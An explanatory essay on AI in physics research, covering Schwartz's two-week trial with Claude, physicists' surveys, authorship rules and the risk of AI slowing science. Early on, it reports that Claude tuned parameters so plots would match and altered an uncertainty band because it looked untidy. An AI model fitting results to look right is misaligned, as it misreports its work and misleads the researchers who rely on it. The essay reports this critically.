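Schwartz based his enthusiasm on a trial in which he supervised Claude Opus 4.5, over about two weeks, through a calculation that he says would normally take a year. The calculation concerned the spray of particles from a collision between an electron and a positron. Physicists describe the shape of the spray with a single number, and at one point in that number's range the usual approximations give meaningless results. Schwartz chose a problem suitable for a second-year graduate student so that he could check every step. He gave the model only written instructions and never edited its files.

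Claude had a professional-looking draft after three days. Reading it closely, Schwartz found that Claude had adjusted parameters to make the plots match and altered an uncertainty band because it looked untidy. The formula the whole paper depended on was also wrong, because Claude had copied it from a different physical system. Schwartz needed hours to find that mistake, but Claude fixed it after a short instruction.

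Schwartz still calls the paper possibly the most important he has written, because of the method, and says "there is no going back". The trial supports both his optimism and Cesarotti's concern. Claude did all the calculations, but only someone who already knew the subject could have stopped it from publishing a false result. The trial was also a single project, described in an account that Anthropic published, and Schwartz expected from the start that he could solve the problem himself.

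Adam Falkowski, a particle theorist in Paris, also hopes for fast progress, and told Wolchover that machine learning could help physicists understand the structure of their theories within a few years. But he thinks experimental particle physics is dying as talented young researchers leave for other fields or data science jobs. He cites the cost of new colliders, the long wait and the lack of any sign that they would find something. Better AI would remove only some of these problems.

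*Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, compares research with the textile industry. Inventors mechanised spinning in the 1760s and made yarn cheap. Spinners suffered, but hand weavers enjoyed decades of high demand until power looms arrived in the early 1800s. In this analogy, pure mathematicians are the spinners and experimental scientists are the weavers. If AI makes ideas and analysis plentiful, demand could rise for people who can run experiments, until robots can run them too. The essay puts such robots "many years away", at least for work with animals, but gives no firm date for the whole change, which it says could take 30 years, 30 months or 30 weeks.

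The analogy holds only if someone will pay for more experiments. Weavers prospered because customers wanted more cloth when it became cheaper. A laboratory with a fixed budget can't hire more technicians just because it has more ideas to test.

### What physicists say when someone asks them

Published replies come from people with strong opinions and time to write, so they may not represent physicists in general. Two professional bodies have sought a wider range of views, but neither asked physicists when AI would replace them.

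*How are physicists feeling about AI?* (APS News, 2026) draws on interviews and talks at the American Physical Society's Global Physics Summit in March 2026. It doesn't give the number of interviews, so it shows a range of opinions but not how common each one is. Nearly all the interviewees were surprised by how quickly AI was improving, and four regularly used it to write code. Abhijit Chakraborty of Virginia Tech said a four- or five-hour coding task could become a 10- to 15-minute conversation. Several interviewees called themselves "cautiously optimistic".

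The same people also saw limits to what AI can do. Theodore MacMillan, a doctoral student at Stanford, said that chatbots overstate the originality of users' ideas, which makes them unreliable for finding out what others have already done. Hilary Egan of the National Laboratory of the Rockies pointed out that AI learns from large amounts of data and rapid feedback, and complex experiments often provide neither. Hers is one of the few comments directly about experimental work, and it matches the experience of robot laboratories, which do best with fast, repeatable tests. In his talk at the summit, Schwartz said that physicists will need "taste", meaning a sense of which problems are worth pursuing.

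The Institute of Physics, the professional body for physicists in the UK and Ireland, ran a survey in September and October 2024 and received 700 complete responses. It reports that 90 per cent of respondents were members, 40 per cent were academics, 30 per cent worked in the private sector and 43 per cent were at a senior stage of their careers.

| Question | Yes | Yes or possibly |
|---|---|---|
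| Does AI offer benefits to physics research and innovation? | 75% | 97% |
| Does AI raise concerns for physics research and innovation? | 69% | 90% |

At least 44 per cent must therefore have answered yes to both questions. Their main concerns were inaccuracy, misuse and results that others can't reproduce. Many worried about losing understanding, though few worried about losing creativity. One feared "a generation of 'physicists' who don't know how to do real physics", which is close to Cesarotti's complaint.

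These answers are weak evidence for or against Kaplan's forecast. The IOP defined AI broadly enough to include statistical methods that physicists have used for decades, and only 16 per cent of respondents said AI was central to their role. People who cared about AI may also have been more likely to reply. Most importantly, the survey is two years old and predates the agents that impressed Woit and von Hippel.

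### Who answers for a paper

Physicists disagree about much of this, but Demers finds the most agreement on the rule that anyone who signs a paper is responsible for what it contains. She is leading work on the American Physical Society's policy statement on AI, which should appear around spring 2027.

Schwartz ran into a version of this rule when he wanted to make Claude a co-author. The preprint server arXiv, where physicists post papers before journals review them, doesn't allow this, on the grounds that a language model can't take responsibility. Schwartz thought this was a good point, so he credited Claude with all the calculations in the acknowledgements and took full responsibility for the science himself. The gluon paper also names only people as authors, although the Harvard Society of Fellows' *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that the group considers it the first significant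 AI-driven discovery in theoretical physics.

Such rules keep people in the process because only a person can sign a paper, and signing puts that person's reputation at risk. Signers therefore have a reason to check the work, which takes expertise and time. If AI wrote a paper every day but a careful check took two weeks, one physicist could check and sign about 26 papers a year. Rachel Burley, the society's chief publications officer, says that keeping "a human in the loop" is critically important.

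The rule is hard to enforce because a physicist can sign a paper without checking it. Schwartz notes that graduate students already put their names on papers they don't fully understand, and that everyone blames the supervisor when something is wrong. People may also stop reviewing papers themselves. A commenter on Woit's *Theoretical Physics Slop* says that at least one journal has begun using AI to write referee reports. The claim is unverified, but if the practice became common, one machine could write a paper and another could approve it, with a human name on both the paper and the review.

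Companies can also bypass journals. In September, Woit proposed that mathematicians borrow a standard from experimental science and require anyone who uses an AI agent to describe exactly how, including the prompts and training data. An advisory group of mathematicians went further and asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. The following week, OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts from a model of this kind. Woit's proposal would also suit physics, since a laboratory that let an agent run its apparatus could publish the agent's logs with the instrument settings.

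Rules could still require a person to take responsibility for research after one is no longer needed. The Transmitter predicts that people will keep validating results until readers trust AI more than other humans to separate truth from hype. Until then, authorship rules limit how fast institutions can replace physicists, even if the models improve faster.

### Whether AI could slow science down

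Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, question the assumption that more automation means faster science. In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), they describe a "production-progress paradox." The numbers of papers and researchers have grown exponentially, but several studies suggest that breakthroughs have not kept up. If scientists already produce more papers than they can turn into progress, producing papers even faster with AI could make the problem worse.

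Narayanan and Kapoor argue that universities and funders reward scientists for publishing, and AI makes publishing easier, so scientists publish more, including work with errors that they lack the expertise to notice. Readers and referees have no more time than before, so they miss more of the errors and more of the good ideas. Narayanan and Kapoor add that scientists may settle for a model that predicts well and stop looking for an explanation. They think institutions can prevent these problems, but only by deliberately reforming how they reward research.

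Theoretical physics provides some of the clearest evidence of rising output. Woit counted about a third more new papers in arXiv's high-energy theory section over three months of 2026 than in earlier years. In August the number was 49 per cent higher than a year before. If physicists spent the same total time reading, they would have a third less time for each paper. Woit attributes the increase to language models, though few of the papers disclose their dependence on AI. He had heard of few significant results among them.

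In July someone used AI to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in mathematics. Less than 15 hours after the counterexample appeared online, a paper on arXiv claimed to draw conclusions from it for quantum field theory. Woit judged the paper, which acknowledged its use of AI, completely worthless. He added that it was not obviously distinguishable from much else in that section of arXiv, so low standards were a problem before AI.

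Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published more, while the range of topics narrowed. Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* explains how both could be true. Scientists want careers and admiration as well as knowledge, and peer review and competitive funding only imperfectly turn those private aims into shared progress. A tool that helps each scientist get ahead can therefore leave science as a whole no better off. Persuasion's *The real reason science is broken* cites a study of more than 2,000 college admissions essays in which each additional human essay added more new ideas to the pool than each additional AI essay, though admissions essays are very different from physics research.

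The slowdown that Narayanan and Kapoor describe began long before language models, so it can't be evidence that AI causes one. A simpler explanation in particle physics is that the Standard Model has passed every test at the Large Hadron Collider, and any new particles may be too heavy for existing machines to produce. Publishing fewer bad papers would not change that. Matt Strassler, a particle physicist affiliated with Harvard, told Wolchover that the field had it easy for 125 years, with one discovery leading to the next, and that this lucky period has ended for now.

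The Transmitter argues that AI will produce more good science as well as more bad, and that everyone benefits if readers can find the good work. To guard against false claims from experimental data, it suggests letting agents explore a public set of measurements, then testing their claims on a second set that the organisers have kept private. A claim based on a chance pattern in the first set would usually fail on the second. This resembles the blinding that physicists already use.

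Terence Tao, a mathematician who has worked with AI tools, takes a middle position. In an interview quoted by a reader of *Some Notes on AI*, he welcomes the large number of new results but says the rest of science must catch up. He says experts can debate one paper and reach a consensus within a few years, but not if a thousand appear every day.

Experimental physics has some protection from this flood, because an AI system can't mass-produce measurements without instruments. Competition for time on those instruments would grow instead. Smidt notes that condensed-matter physicists may depend on a few hours at a single X-ray beamline. A facility might receive 300 proposals a year and have time for 100 experiments. If AI helped scientists write 900 proposals, the facility would still run 100 experiments, but its reviewers would have three times as much to read. The extra proposals would speed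 up physics only if the best 100 of the 900 were better than the best 100 of the 300 and the reviewers could still find them.
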